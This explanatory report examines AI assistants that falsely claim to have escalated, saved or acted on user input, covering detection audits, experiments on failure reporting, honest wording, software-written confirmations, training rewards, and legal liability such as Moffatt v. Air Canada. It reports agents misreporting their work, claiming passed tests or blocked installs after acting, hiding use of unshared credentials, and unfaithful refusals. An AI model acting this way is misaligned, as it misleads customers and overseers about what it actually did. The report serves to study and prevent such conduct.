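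Vague wording is harder to classify. "I've noted that" could mean that the assistant saved a note or only that it understood. "This will get the attention it deserves" may not claim any action, though an upset customer could easily read it as an escalation. The company could report two rates, one that counts only explicit claims and one that includes vague ones. It could also ask customers what they thought the sentence meant.

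About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". A log can show that the agent changed the code, but the bug may still be there. To support the claim, the log must also show that the change was later tested. In one of their examples, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files.

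### What outsiders can do

An outside auditor can use test accounts to report real but minor faults to the assistant. The auditor includes a distinctive detail in each report, saves every claim the assistant makes about what will happen to it, and later asks the company's human support staff to find the report. Tau2-bench works in much the same way, except that its testers are simulated and can read the database.

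Silence from the company is ambiguous, because staff may be slow. The auditor can control for this by sending half of the reports through the official form. Suppose 20 of the 50 reports sent through the form get a reply from a person, but none of the 50 given to the assistant do, although it claimed to have passed them all on. The assistant's reports are then probably not arriving, or are going somewhere nobody checks.

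A modest number of tests can rule out a high rate of false claims. If 5% of the assistant's confirmations were false, the chance that 60 independent confirmations would all be true is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who traced 60 reports and found every one could be fairly confident that the rate was below 5% for reports of that kind. To rule out a rate of 1%, the auditor would need about 300 tests. These audits take up support staff's time, so the auditor should keep them small and never fake an emergency.

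An ordinary user can ask for a reference number and then check it through a separate channel, using contact details from the company's website rather than the chat. Asking the support agent what the ticket is about before describing the problem works best, since a helpful agent may otherwise just agree. If the agent can't find the number, that is a strong warning sign but not proof, because large companies often have several ticket systems. If the assistant said it saved a preference or profile, the user can look for it in the list of saved memories.

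Donated chats can show what kinds of claims assistants make and in which situations. They usually don't include the action log, so researchers can prove a claim false only if the assistant had no tool that could have made it true, or if the company confirms that it was false, as OpenAI did in Brooks's case. People who donate chats may also have had unusually bad experiences.

Researchers can't detect a false acknowledgement from logs alone, because they also need to see what the assistant told the user. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to repeat their study outside coding, but one collection they considered recorded only the agents' actions and screen positions, not what the agents wrote. Researchers need people to donate both the conversation and the logs, but for support chats, normally only the company has the logs.

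### Why "did you really?" is a poor test

A user learns nothing by asking an assistant whether it escalated their input if the assistant would say "yes" either way.

When Brooks demanded proof, ChatGPT only made more claims. According to Adler in Futurism, it also could not determine whether an automatic flag existed, so Brooks could not have found out from even an honest answer.

Models also describe their own tendencies inaccurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do in a described situation with what they actually did, and found a correlation of only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. When tested for sycophancy, the models almost always denied it. The study covered general tendencies rather than claims about a particular ticket, but it is a good reason to distrust an assistant's assurance that it wouldn't make something up.

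Training a model to confess helps detect false claims, but some are still missed. In the OpenAI experiment described in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model failed to confess in about 7% of the cases in which it had made something up, or 2.9% of all cases. Models can also confess falsely, as described earlier, so neither a denial nor a confession is conclusive.

The question can still be worth asking if the assistant has a tool for looking up tickets, because it may prompt a real search. But the user can't see whether the search took place, and the model could invent the result too. A user who needs the report to arrive should send it through the official form, whatever the assistant answers.

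## What should an honest assistant say, and how can builders secure it?

An honest assistant should say it has done something only after software has confirmed it. Otherwise, it should say that it can't and tell the user about a route that works. The published rules for ChatGPT and Claude already forbid most false acknowledgements in general terms. In two experiments, instructions that gave models an explicit way to report failure cut false reports to about 1%, but in a third, one of those instructions made a model less honest. Builders are therefore safer if software, rather than the model, writes the confirmation.

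### The written rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version tells the assistant not to mislead users, either through "intentionally untrue statements" or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding (OpenAI, 2025). It also tells the assistant to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions".

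The duty to be forthright applies directly to statements about actions, such as "I've let the team know". Unlike the ban on untrue statements, it doesn't depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a model.

OpenAI also rules out white lies. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The assistant may not say it is sure she will, because that would be a lie to reduce his anxiety. An assistant would be telling the same kind of lie if it wrote "Someone is already looking into it" just to calm a customer.

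None of the examples in the section on lying involves a complaint, a ticket or a saved preference. The section mentions escalation once: if the assistant breaks the chain of command (the order of priority among its instructions), it must stop and "proactively escalate to a human". A model with no tool for contacting staff can do this only by telling the user.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false premises. The notes don't describe the new section further, but its title suggests that it is relevant to false acknowledgements. The change on false premises could matter too, since a user may write "you reported this yesterday, so what happened?" when the assistant reported nothing.

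Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the rule against lying, but only with an explicit instruction. In one of the Spec's examples, a company tells its bot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the bot may claim not to know.

The right response is less clear if an operator writes "reassure upset customers that their case is being escalated" but forgets to connect a tool. The operator hasn't asked for a lie and probably thinks the sentence is true. OpenAI also tells the assistant to be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction, which favours an honest reply. But according to the comment on the Fred example, the model should comply with developers' requests "without trying to police the truth", which could be read as permission to reassure the customer. The exception would apply more clearly if the operator wrote "say the case has been escalated even though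 it hasn't", although OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks for an assistant that is very helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". The constitution's text, as reproduced in the essay *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, lets operators limit what Claude does for users but not turn Claude against them. It also forbids deceiving users in ways "that could cause real harm or that they would object to".

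By that test, an operator may prevent Claude from escalating anything, but Claude may not pretend that it has. A customer waiting for a refund would certainly object to that pretence. A user might not object to being falsely told that Claude has noted their preference for short answers, so this rule, read alone, is weaker on trivial cases than OpenAI's ban on white lies.

Neither rule needs to stop an assistant from playing a role. The blogger thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic treats "performative assertions", such as speaking as a character, separately from lies. If someone asks Claude to play a call-centre worker so that they can practise complaining, Claude doesn't deceive them by saying "I've passed that to my manager".

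These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it. The most specific published instruction on feedback is still the one in Claude's system prompt, which lets Claude point a dissatisfied person to the thumbs-down button.

### Wording for the four kinds of claim

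The table lists suggested honest replies for each kind of claim. The middle column is for an assistant with no suitable tool, and the last is for one whose tool has just reported success.

| Claim | No suitable tool | After a successful tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | "I can't save that for other chats, but I'll keep my answers short in this one." | "I've saved 'prefers short answers'. You can check it in your list of saved memories." |
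| Escalated | "I can't send this to anyone at the company. The support form goes to the billing team, and I can help you write the message." | "I've opened ticket 4821 with the billing team. I don't know when someone will read it." |
| Acted upon | "I can't fix the app, but I can help you copy your remaining notes somewhere safe." | "I've switched your receipts to English. The next one should show the change." |
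| Promised | "I can't work on this between your messages, so I won't be able to update you later. Let's see what we can do now." | "I've set a reminder for Thursday at 2pm. It's in your reminders list." |

The reply about ticket 4821 does not promise a review, because the tool has confirmed only that the ticket exists. If the billing team answers within two working days, the operator can put that in the system prompt, and the assistant can then truthfully tell users.

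Polite phrases need some care too, because they can imply that something was done. "Thanks for flagging this" suggests that somebody has received a flag, whereas "thanks for explaining what happened" and "I'm sorry you lost your notes" don't.

Sometimes the assistant can't know whether an action worked. A call that times out may have created a ticket before the connection failed. The assistant could write, "I tried to send your report, but I got no confirmation that it arrived. Please send it through the form as well." If both reports arrive, staff can close the duplicate in about a minute. Repeating a refund or a payment is riskier, so in those cases the assistant should advise the user to check their account before asking again.

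OpenAI's rule of thumb is to communicate uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does. It applies here because a user who reads "I've reported it" will not send the form, but probably would if they knew the report might be lost.

An assistant that has made a false claim should correct it without being asked: "I told you I had reported this. I hadn't, and I have no way to." The correction should not include another doubtful promise, as happened when Facebook's assistant offered Daniel Fisk Bennett a real support request after admitting its false claim.

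### Denying an ability the assistant has

Training or instructing an assistant to be modest can cause the opposite error, making it deny an ability it has. Sethi and colleagues, whose experiment on failed tools appeared earlier, counted what they call unfaithful refusals. In their example, a bank assistant's balance lookup tool returns garbled text, and the assistant tells the customer that it can't access account balances. It is right to withhold the garbled value, but it gives a false reason, so the customer won't think to try again in five minutes.

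In the main experiment, these refusals made up only 12 of 688 replies under a neutral prompt and one of 688 under a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's result. But Sethi and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh in which adding safety language to the prompt led to more of them. An operator who adds "never claim abilities you don't have" could make the assistant refuse to open tickets.

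A false denial also loses reports. In the invented lost-notes example above, an assistant that had a working tool but denied having it would probably produce about 60 reports instead of 196.

Falsely denying a completed action can be worse than falsely claiming one. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes an agent that used a colleague's personal key to install a software update on six servers. It then asked for permission, didn't get it, and reported that the installation could not go ahead. Someone who believed that report would have no reason to check the servers.

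The best protection against both errors is probably an accurate list of what the assistant can and can't do, placed in the system prompt. "You can open billing tickets. You can't contact the developers, and nobody will call the customer back" is more useful than a general instruction to be honest. Software can generate the list from the tools that are connected, so the line about tickets changes when the ticket system is down. A list typed by hand will go out of date, and the assistant will then confidently repeat its errors.

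Researchers who look for false denials need the same list. Sethi and colleagues included questions the tool was never meant to answer. When the model truthfully said so, the AI judge sometimes labelled the reply a false excuse. A person checked ten of those labels and confirmed none.

### Does an honest reply have to be cold?

A customer who has just lost a year of notes may find "I can't report this" unfriendly. Some operators will worry that honest refusals lower their ratings, and that may be true of ratings collected at the end of the chat.

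Much of the coldness comes from stopping after the refusal. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI rejects both the reply "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill is ibuprofen. In the approved reply, the assistant says it can't quite make out the label and asks for the name of the medication. This is just as honest as the blunt refusal, and the user knows what to do next.

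An honest assistant can also be sympathetic. In the approved reply to the man who cheated, the assistant acknowledges how hard his situation is, says it can't predict what his girlfriend will do, and offers to talk it through. Anthropic says its constitution advises Claude on "balancing honesty with compassion".

To a person in crisis, an assistant could write: "I can't bring anyone into this chat. Please call a crisis line now, and you can keep writing to me while you do." The last clause describes something the user can do. "I'll stay right here with you" sounds warmer but implies that the model would notice if the person stopped replying, which it can't.

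There is some evidence that honest replies can also be more useful. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues described below, the instructions that reduced false claims also raised the share of replies that annotators judged useful, from 74.9% to 98.8%. The annotators rated the replies for usefulness, not warmth, so the result doesn't show that upset customers would prefer the honest ones.

### Giving the model a way to report failure

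Rules and sample sentences help only if the model detects that something went wrong. In the tool-failure experiment by Sethi and colleagues, the model reported plain errors honestly but often gave dishonest replies after silent failures, in which the tool returned "ok" but no usable data. The experiment used 1,024 questions about private records, such as a bank balance, a patient's latest blood test or a product's stock level, and the main results cover the 688 that the tool was designed to answer.

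Across six kinds of silent failure, an average of about 19% of replies were dishonest, but the rate depended on what the tool returned. It was 3.5% when the text broke off before the value, 23.3% when the value was garbled, and 45.3% when "[REDACTED]" had replaced it.

The pattern makes sense if the model writes an answer whenever something fills the place where the answer should be. A ticketing tool can fail in the same way if it returns "ok" without a ticket number, because the assistant then has to infer from the missing number that no ticket exists.

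The researchers then tried adding instructions to the prompt. All three instructions in the table told the model to check the result. Only the last also gave it a label for failure, by requiring it to write a line with either "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer.

| Prompt | Dishonest replies out of 688 |
|---|---|
| Base your answer on the tool's result | 97 (14.1%) |
| The same, plus an instruction to check the result | 45 (6.5%) |
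| An instruction to check the result, replacing the original one | 31 (4.5%) |
| The original, plus an instruction to check the result and first write "OK" or "FAILED" | 6 (0.9%) |

Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model is allowed to do anything other than answer when it detects a problem. If the prompt mentions no alternative to answering, the model has to answer anyway, whereas the "FAILED" option lets it output that word instead. The order may also help, because "FAILED" is already part of the text the model is continuing when it starts on the answer.

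Software can also read the status line easily. When the model wrote "FAILED", its reply was honest more than 99% of the time, but when it left the line out, it made up or passed on a bad value nearly half the time. A builder could therefore hold back any reply without the line.

A support assistant would need different states, perhaps "SENT", "FAILED", "UNCONFIRMED" and "NO TOOL", and would have to choose one before writing anything about a complaint. "NO TOOL" would have applied when Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI. Nobody seems to have tested such a set.

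The improvement was smaller when the researchers added the line to the standard prompts of popular frameworks for building agents. Dishonest replies fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. The researchers tested the line only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model.

The experiment can't show the line's downsides, because every tool result in it was unusable. A model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. In a real product, it would tell customers that their tickets had failed when they had gone through, and staff would receive duplicate complaints.

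A builder could instead fix the tool. Sethi and colleagues propose turning silent failures into plain errors before the model sees them, though they haven't tested it. For tickets, a small program could look up each new ticket after the tool reports success and return an error if it finds nothing. The lookup adds a short delay, and a ticket that is slow to appear would look like a failure. But the model would only have to notice an error message, which it did reliably in this experiment.

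### When the user pushes for an answer

A plain error message doesn't always stop an assistant from claiming success. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. For instance, a web page wouldn't load, an attachment was missing, or a program crashed before its tests finished. When the models had no special instructions, 22.8% of their replies still claimed a success that hadn't happened.

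The users' messages were different in the previous experiment, which may explain why its clean results after an error seem to contradict these. Zhu and colleagues put pressure on the model in four-fifths of the tasks. In the three models for which they published rates by type of pressure, false claims were close to zero in the neutral tasks and when the user was in a hurry or said what answer they expected. The rate reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between answers, and false claims were common when the user pushed the model to conceal the failure. Each kind of pressure came with different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

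Zhu and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. The first asked for an accurate and helpful reply. The second also told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed or done, and to disclose the problem and suggest a next step. The third, which they call an evidence contract, made the model fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table gives the share of replies that falsely claimed success.

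| Model | Accurate and helpful | Told to be transparent | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

Telling models to be transparent worked well for some and poorly for others, so an operator who relies on this instruction should test it on the model they use. The four fields worked for all six models. They also cut the share of replies with invented details, such as a description of a missing attachment, from 28.3% to 0.8%.

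For a complaint that wasn't sent, the status field might read "your report has not been sent", the evidence field "the reporting tool timed out", the limitation field "I can't reach the team any other way", and the next action field "use the support form". Few companies would want to show customers something so stiff, so the model could fill in the fields out of sight and software could turn them into a normal sentence.

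The annotators could often guess which instructions a model had received, because the four fields are easy to recognize, and the researchers don't report having a second person check the labels. The instructions also changed several things at once, so it isn't clear whether the evidence field caused most of the effect. As in the previous experiment, every tool had failed, and nobody measured how often the fields would make a model's reply express doubt about an action that had succeeded.

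### When a reporting form backfires

Fayyazi and colleagues tried the four fields in a different situation. Their agents did simulated office work in which some actions were forbidden. The researchers compared ways of asking for a final report from agents that had broken a rule.

Overall, the form helped Muse a lot, helped Qwen3.8 a little, made almost no difference to Gemma-4 and made gpt-oss worse. The share of gpt-oss's reports that falsely claimed to have followed the rules rose from 16% to 42%.

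In one session, for example, the agent needed sales figures and used a colleague's access code that was marked as not to be shared. When asked only to write its report, gpt-oss described the export and didn't mention the code. When it had to fill in the form's "limitation" field, it went further and falsely wrote that none of the steps had run into policy violations or errors.

Zhu and colleagues' tasks showed the model the failure clearly, usually as the last thing it read. In this session, the export had worked by the time gpt-oss wrote its report, and the model had to recognize for itself that it had done something wrong. A complaint form could go wrong in the same way, because an assistant that hasn't escalated anything may still enter a team's name in a field called "escalated to". Builders can reduce the risk by having software fill in every field it can from the action log, and by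 allowing "nobody" as an entry.

Showing the model its own log does not fully solve the problem either. Fayyazi and colleagues tried this in a group of rule-breaking sessions where the agents had acted first and then asked for permission as though they had not yet acted. Inserting a true record of the agent's actions before it wrote its report reduced false reports only from 80% to 71%.

### Letting software write the confirmation

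The remaining errors matter less if users don't have to rely on the model's sentence. A company can have its software display the confirmation:

1. The model calls the ticket tool with a summary of the complaint.
2. The ticket system creates the ticket and returns its number.
3. The software shows a notice outside the model's message, such as "Ticket 4821 sent to Billing at 14:02", with the text of the ticket.
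4. If no ticket exists, the software shows no notice.

The model can't make the notice appear by writing about it. The notice also has to look different from anything the model can type, because a model can type a bold line with a tick and a number. Fisk Bennett's fake case number appeared in the assistant's own message, where nothing distinguished it from a real one.

ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice already works roughly like this, but in the conversation about the food kiosk it appeared directly above a false promise. The user could easily have taken it as confirming the whole message. A notice that showed what the software had saved, such as "Saved: reply in English", would have been harder to misread.

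The model can still write "I've let the team know" when no notice appears beside the message, and some users won't realize that the notice is missing. The company may therefore also want to compare the message with the action log before showing it. Most chat products display a reply as the model writes it, so this check would delay the reply briefly. It would also block some true statements by mistake.

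A notice that a complaint was filed should serve as a receipt the user can check later. The ticket system could email the user a copy of the complaint and a link to a page that shows whether anyone has opened the complaint. The page should get this status directly from the ticket system, without going through a model. This would help users tell a slow reply from a lost report, which Vecchioni couldn't do during a month of waiting for Anthropic's support team.

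Receipts have drawbacks that may explain why companies don't always offer them. A page that shows "not yet opened" for three weeks reveals the backlog. An emailed receipt about a medical or sexual matter may arrive in an inbox the user shares. Receipts also conflict with anonymity. Anthropic detaches rated conversations from the user's ID, so it couldn't easily tell the user later what became of the feedback. A random code that only the user holds would allow anonymous checking, but a user who lost the code could no longer check.

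### Building the missing tool

The most direct remedy is to make the claim true. If an assistant can send complaints to the developers, as Ninjo's can, it has much less reason to claim falsely that it did. Connecting a tool to a ticket system is usually simple, and most of the work comes afterwards, when somebody has to read the tickets.

Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day and 2% of them contain a complaint, which makes 20,000 reports. At three minutes each, reading them takes 1,000 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 125 people. If software groups the duplicates and leaves 1,000 distinct problems, the work drops to 50 hours, or a day's work for about six people.

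Once reports are grouped, though, the assistant can no longer honestly tell most users, "A person will read your report." It could instead say, "I've added this to the reports about lost notes. The team looks at how many there are, but may not read yours."

A reporting tool also sends parts of a private conversation to strangers. In its rules for sensitive actions, OpenAI tells the assistant that when it asks for confirmation, it should make clear what information it will send and who will receive it. Showing the user a draft and waiting for approval, as Typewise does, would satisfy this rule and let the user correct a bad summary. The extra step will make some people give up before sending anything.

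People can also misuse the tool, for example by getting the assistant to file hundreds of false reports about a competitor's product. Limiting reports per account would help, but the assistant then needs an honest reply for users who reach the limit.

Adding one tool may make an assistant more likely to make false claims about other tools, so a company that connects a ticket tool should also test what its assistant says when someone asks for a refund or a phone call.

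### Rewarding the admission

Prompts and notices don't change a model's habits. Companies that train models can try to change them by rewarding models for admitting failure, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete. Sethi and colleagues suggest training models on the "OK" or "FAILED" line too, but haven't tried it.

The size of the reward is a difficult choice. Suppose a model earns one point for finishing a job and saying so, and *a* points for admitting that it failed. A false claim of success also earns one point if the grader believes it, and loses one if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share *d* of false claims, a false claim earns on average

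(1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*

If a grader gives 1 point for a false claim it misses and −1 for one it catches, the reward needed for admitting failure depends on how many it catches. A grader that catches only 20% of false claims gives them an average of 0.6 points, so an admission has to earn more than that. A grader that checks the action log and catches 90% gives them an average of −0.8, so even a very small reward for admitting failure is enough.

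A large reward for admissions has a disadvantage, because it makes giving up attractive. Suppose more work would give the model a chance *p* of finishing, and it would admit failure otherwise. The extra work then raises its expected score by

*p* × (1 − *a*)

If *p* is 50%, the gain is 0.45 points when an admission earns 0.1, but only 0.15 when an admission earns 0.7. A company with a weak grader must therefore choose between a model that makes false claims and one that gives up early. A grader with access to the log avoids much of this conflict, because it can give admissions a low score and still make them the better option.

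Overdoing the reward could also lead an assistant to admit to errors it did not make, as one of OpenAI's models has done. A customer wrongly told "I'm afraid the refund didn't go through" may request it again.

A shop or bank that rents a model from another company often has little control over how the model is trained, but it can choose one that does well on tests like these. It also has full control over the prompt, the tools and the notices on its own screen.

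## Who is legally responsible?

A company is usually responsible for what its own support assistant tells customers, even if nobody there meant to deceive them. The best-known ruling comes from a Canadian small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. Consumer-protection law in the United States and the European Union can also cover a false acknowledgement, even without proof of intent to deceive. New rules in California and New York City deal mainly with companies that don't let customers reach a person. Claims against the maker of a general chatbot are harder, because the user often can't show a loss.

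In an invented example, a customer has until 30 June to ask an online shop to take back a $400 coffee machine. On 20 June she tells the shop's AI assistant that she wants a refund, and it replies, "I've submitted your request. Your ticket number is 58213." There is no ticket. She waits, and on 8 July an employee tells her she has missed the deadline.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee admitted that the chatbot had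 used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by relying on. The table applies the tribunal's five requirements to the coffee machine.

| The customer must show | Moffatt's case | The coffee machine |
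|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | The airline was selling Moffatt a service | The shop sold her the machine |
| An untrue or misleading statement | Air Canada did not allow late applications | There is no ticket |
| Negligence | Air Canada took too little care over the chatbot's accuracy | Depends on how the shop tested and checked its assistant |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another | She couldn't see the ticket system |
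| A resulting loss | The difference between the fares | $400, if the shop would have accepted a request made in time |

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. By the same reasoning, the shop couldn't blame its assistant for the ticket number.

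The coffee-machine customer has a slightly better case on reliance than Moffatt did, because she couldn't have found out from the shop's website that ticket 58213 didn't exist. Moffatt could have found the correct policy on a page one click away, although the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of Air Canada's website against another.

Negligence could be harder for her to prove. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the airline had little basis for claiming it had been careful. A shop would have a real defence if it compared every confirmation with the action log and could show that it missed this one because of a rare fault, but not if it had instructed its assistant to reassure people without connecting it to a ticket tool.

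She would also need evidence of what the assistant wrote. Moffatt had kept a screenshot. Many support chats disappear when the customer closes the window, and the company may then hold the only copy.

In common-law countries, a misrepresentation usually has to concern a past or present fact. "I've submitted your request" qualifies, but "someone will email you by Friday" is a promise, and a customer who relied only on that promise might need to bring a contract claim instead.

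### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. It decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The tribunal made two addition errors that each lowered the damages by C$10, so by its own method the damages should have been C$670.88.

The tribunal's ruling carries limited weight, though that does not make its reasoning wrong. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that it is not a court decision. The legal academic Steve Hedley told a mailing list of fellow specialists that it was "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental development, because earlier law had already made people liable for automated tools they had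 programmed in advance. That is probably the best reason to expect courts to agree with the ruling, since the tribunal hardly needed a new principle to hold a company to what its website said.

Later commentary still relies heavily on one case, Moffatt. *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article from the payments-industry news site PYMNTS, dates companies' legal exposure for chatbot statements to that case.

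Courts reached opposite results in two 2025 rulings on a different wrong, chatbots' false statements about third parties. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. A Hamburg court provisionally barred Elon Musk's company xAI from spreading a false claim by its chatbot Grok about how the campaign group Campact is funded. Neither plaintiff had relied on a chatbot's promise, so the rulings are of little help with the coffee machine.

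### Holding the company to the assistant's word

The customer might do better to argue that she met the deadline. She told the shop on 20 June that she wanted a refund, through a channel it had provided for such requests.

Under the rule of apparent authority, a business can be bound by an agent it has led customers to trust, even if the agent exceeded its real powers. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that the rule should apply to support chatbots, which carry the company's brand and speak in its name. Customers can't tell which of a chatbot's promises the company has authorized, while the company chooses the chatbot and can monitor it.

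Hinojosa mainly discusses promises such as discounts. A related rule in US agency law may be more useful for false acknowledgements. Under that rule, telling an agent something counts as telling the company if the agent appears to have authority to receive the message. If a court applied this to the assistant, the customer's request would count as received on time, and the missing ticket would be the shop's internal problem. She wouldn't have to show that the shop was careless. She might also invoke estoppel, which can stop a company from enforcing a deadline that its statement led the customer to miss.

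The shop's best defense would be a term requiring customers to request refunds only through a particular form. How strong that defense was would depend on whether the customer had seen the term and whether the assistant had appeared to submit the form for her.

Reliance also has to be reasonable. Hinojosa describes a social-media post about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Few people would think the customer was misled, but someone who asks for a refund and receives a ticket number has not pressed the chatbot into giving that answer.

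Daniel Fisk Bennett would be in a weaker position, because he told Facebook's assistant that he suspected a lie. Meta could argue that he didn't believe the escalation claim, or shouldn't have. He could reply that he asked because he was unsure, and that the assistant answered with a case number.

The shop may have rented its assistant from another company, but that makes little difference to the customer, who dealt with the shop and has no contract with the supplier. Whether the shop can recover its $400 from the supplier depends on their contract.

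### Deception without intent

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The three conditions do not include intent, and the invented ticket number meets them all fairly easily. It is specific, customers normally trust ticket numbers, and it gives them a reason not to send the form.

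Even so, the FTC is unlikely to get the customer's $400 back. It brings cases in the public interest, usually over a pattern of conduct, and she can't sue under the FTC Act herself. If the company hasn't broken a specific FTC rule, the commission generally has to win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent before it can recover money. What the company knew can therefore affect refunds, although the FTC doesn't have to prove it to establish deception. Complaints the company had received about invented tickets would be important evidence of that knowledge.

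States have similar laws, most of which let customers sue. State attorneys general can enforce them too, and Fisk Bennett complained to Washington's.

EU law fits the example even more closely. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits false information that is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It lists complaint handling and after-sale assistance among the subjects this information can concern. A "decision" includes not exercising a contractual right, so waiting instead of sending the refund form would count. Since 2022, member states have had to give consumers harmed by such practices access to remedies, including compensation.

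In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a very similar mistake by the Hungarian cable company UPC, though no chatbot was involved. A customer asked when his billing period ended so that he could cancel then. UPC gave him the wrong date, and he had to pay for a few extra days. The court held that one wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading commercial practice, even if the company made an honest mistake and the customer could have worked out the right date himself. An EU shop whose assistant invented a single ticket number would therefore have trouble defending itself by calling this an isolated glitch.

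The EU's Digital Services Act places further duties on large platforms. It prohibits them from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, although this ban does not apply to practices the directive already covers. The act also requires a platform to confirm receipt when an identifiable user reports illegal content through its reporting system. A false confirmation from a chatbot would not satisfy that duty, because the platform would have received nothing through the system.

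In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used deceptive design in their tools for reporting illegal content. It objected to unnecessary steps that could confuse or discourage people. This is the closest regulatory finding to the subject, but it concerned tools that made reporting difficult, whereas a false acknowledgement makes reporting seem easier than it is.

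### A right to reach a person

California and New York City are each trying to stop companies from keeping customers stuck talking to machines. The governor of California signed the state's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), on 28 September. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its rule on 20 October. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports the rule's scope and fines, and *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its provisions in more detail. The city accepted comments until 18 December (*NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal*, Newsroom America, 2026), so the wording may still change.

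| | California | New York City (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with over $500 million in annual US revenue, with some exceptions | Any that do business in the city |
| Systems covered | Online chat and telephone support | Any in which technology does all or nearly all the communicating, including old phone menus |
| How to reach a person | A common command, menu choice or spoken request, during business hours | One step, such as "Press 0", or an alternative such as a callback |
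| Timing | A good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to book a call within one business day | An estimated wait, or a stated time for a callback |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each further violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 for each further violation |

The California law bans companies from presenting a chatbot as a human but doesn't mention false claims of escalation. It would cover an assistant that pretended to be a human agent who had just taken over, but not one that only promised that an agent was coming.

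Such a promise could still be evidence of a breach. Suppose the coffee-machine customer asks for a person and the assistant replies, "I've escalated this, and an agent will be in touch soon." If no agent connects within 15 minutes, the company has to rely on the appointment option, and "soon" is not a specific time. The breach would be the failure to provide an agent, so the company would be in the same position if the assistant had said nothing.

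In the original example, she never asks for a person, so the 15-minute rule doesn't apply. Even if she had asked, the company would have a defence. It meets the good-faith requirement if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, so an occasional invented handover might not count against it. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, but it leaves other legal duties in place, so she could still sue for misrepresentation.

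The law's definition of "services" leaves out those that offer both free and paid options. On its face, that would exclude ChatGPT and Claude, even for paying subscribers. An earlier California law requires food-delivery platforms to promptly connect customers to a human if automation can't solve the problem, according to Customer Experience Dive.

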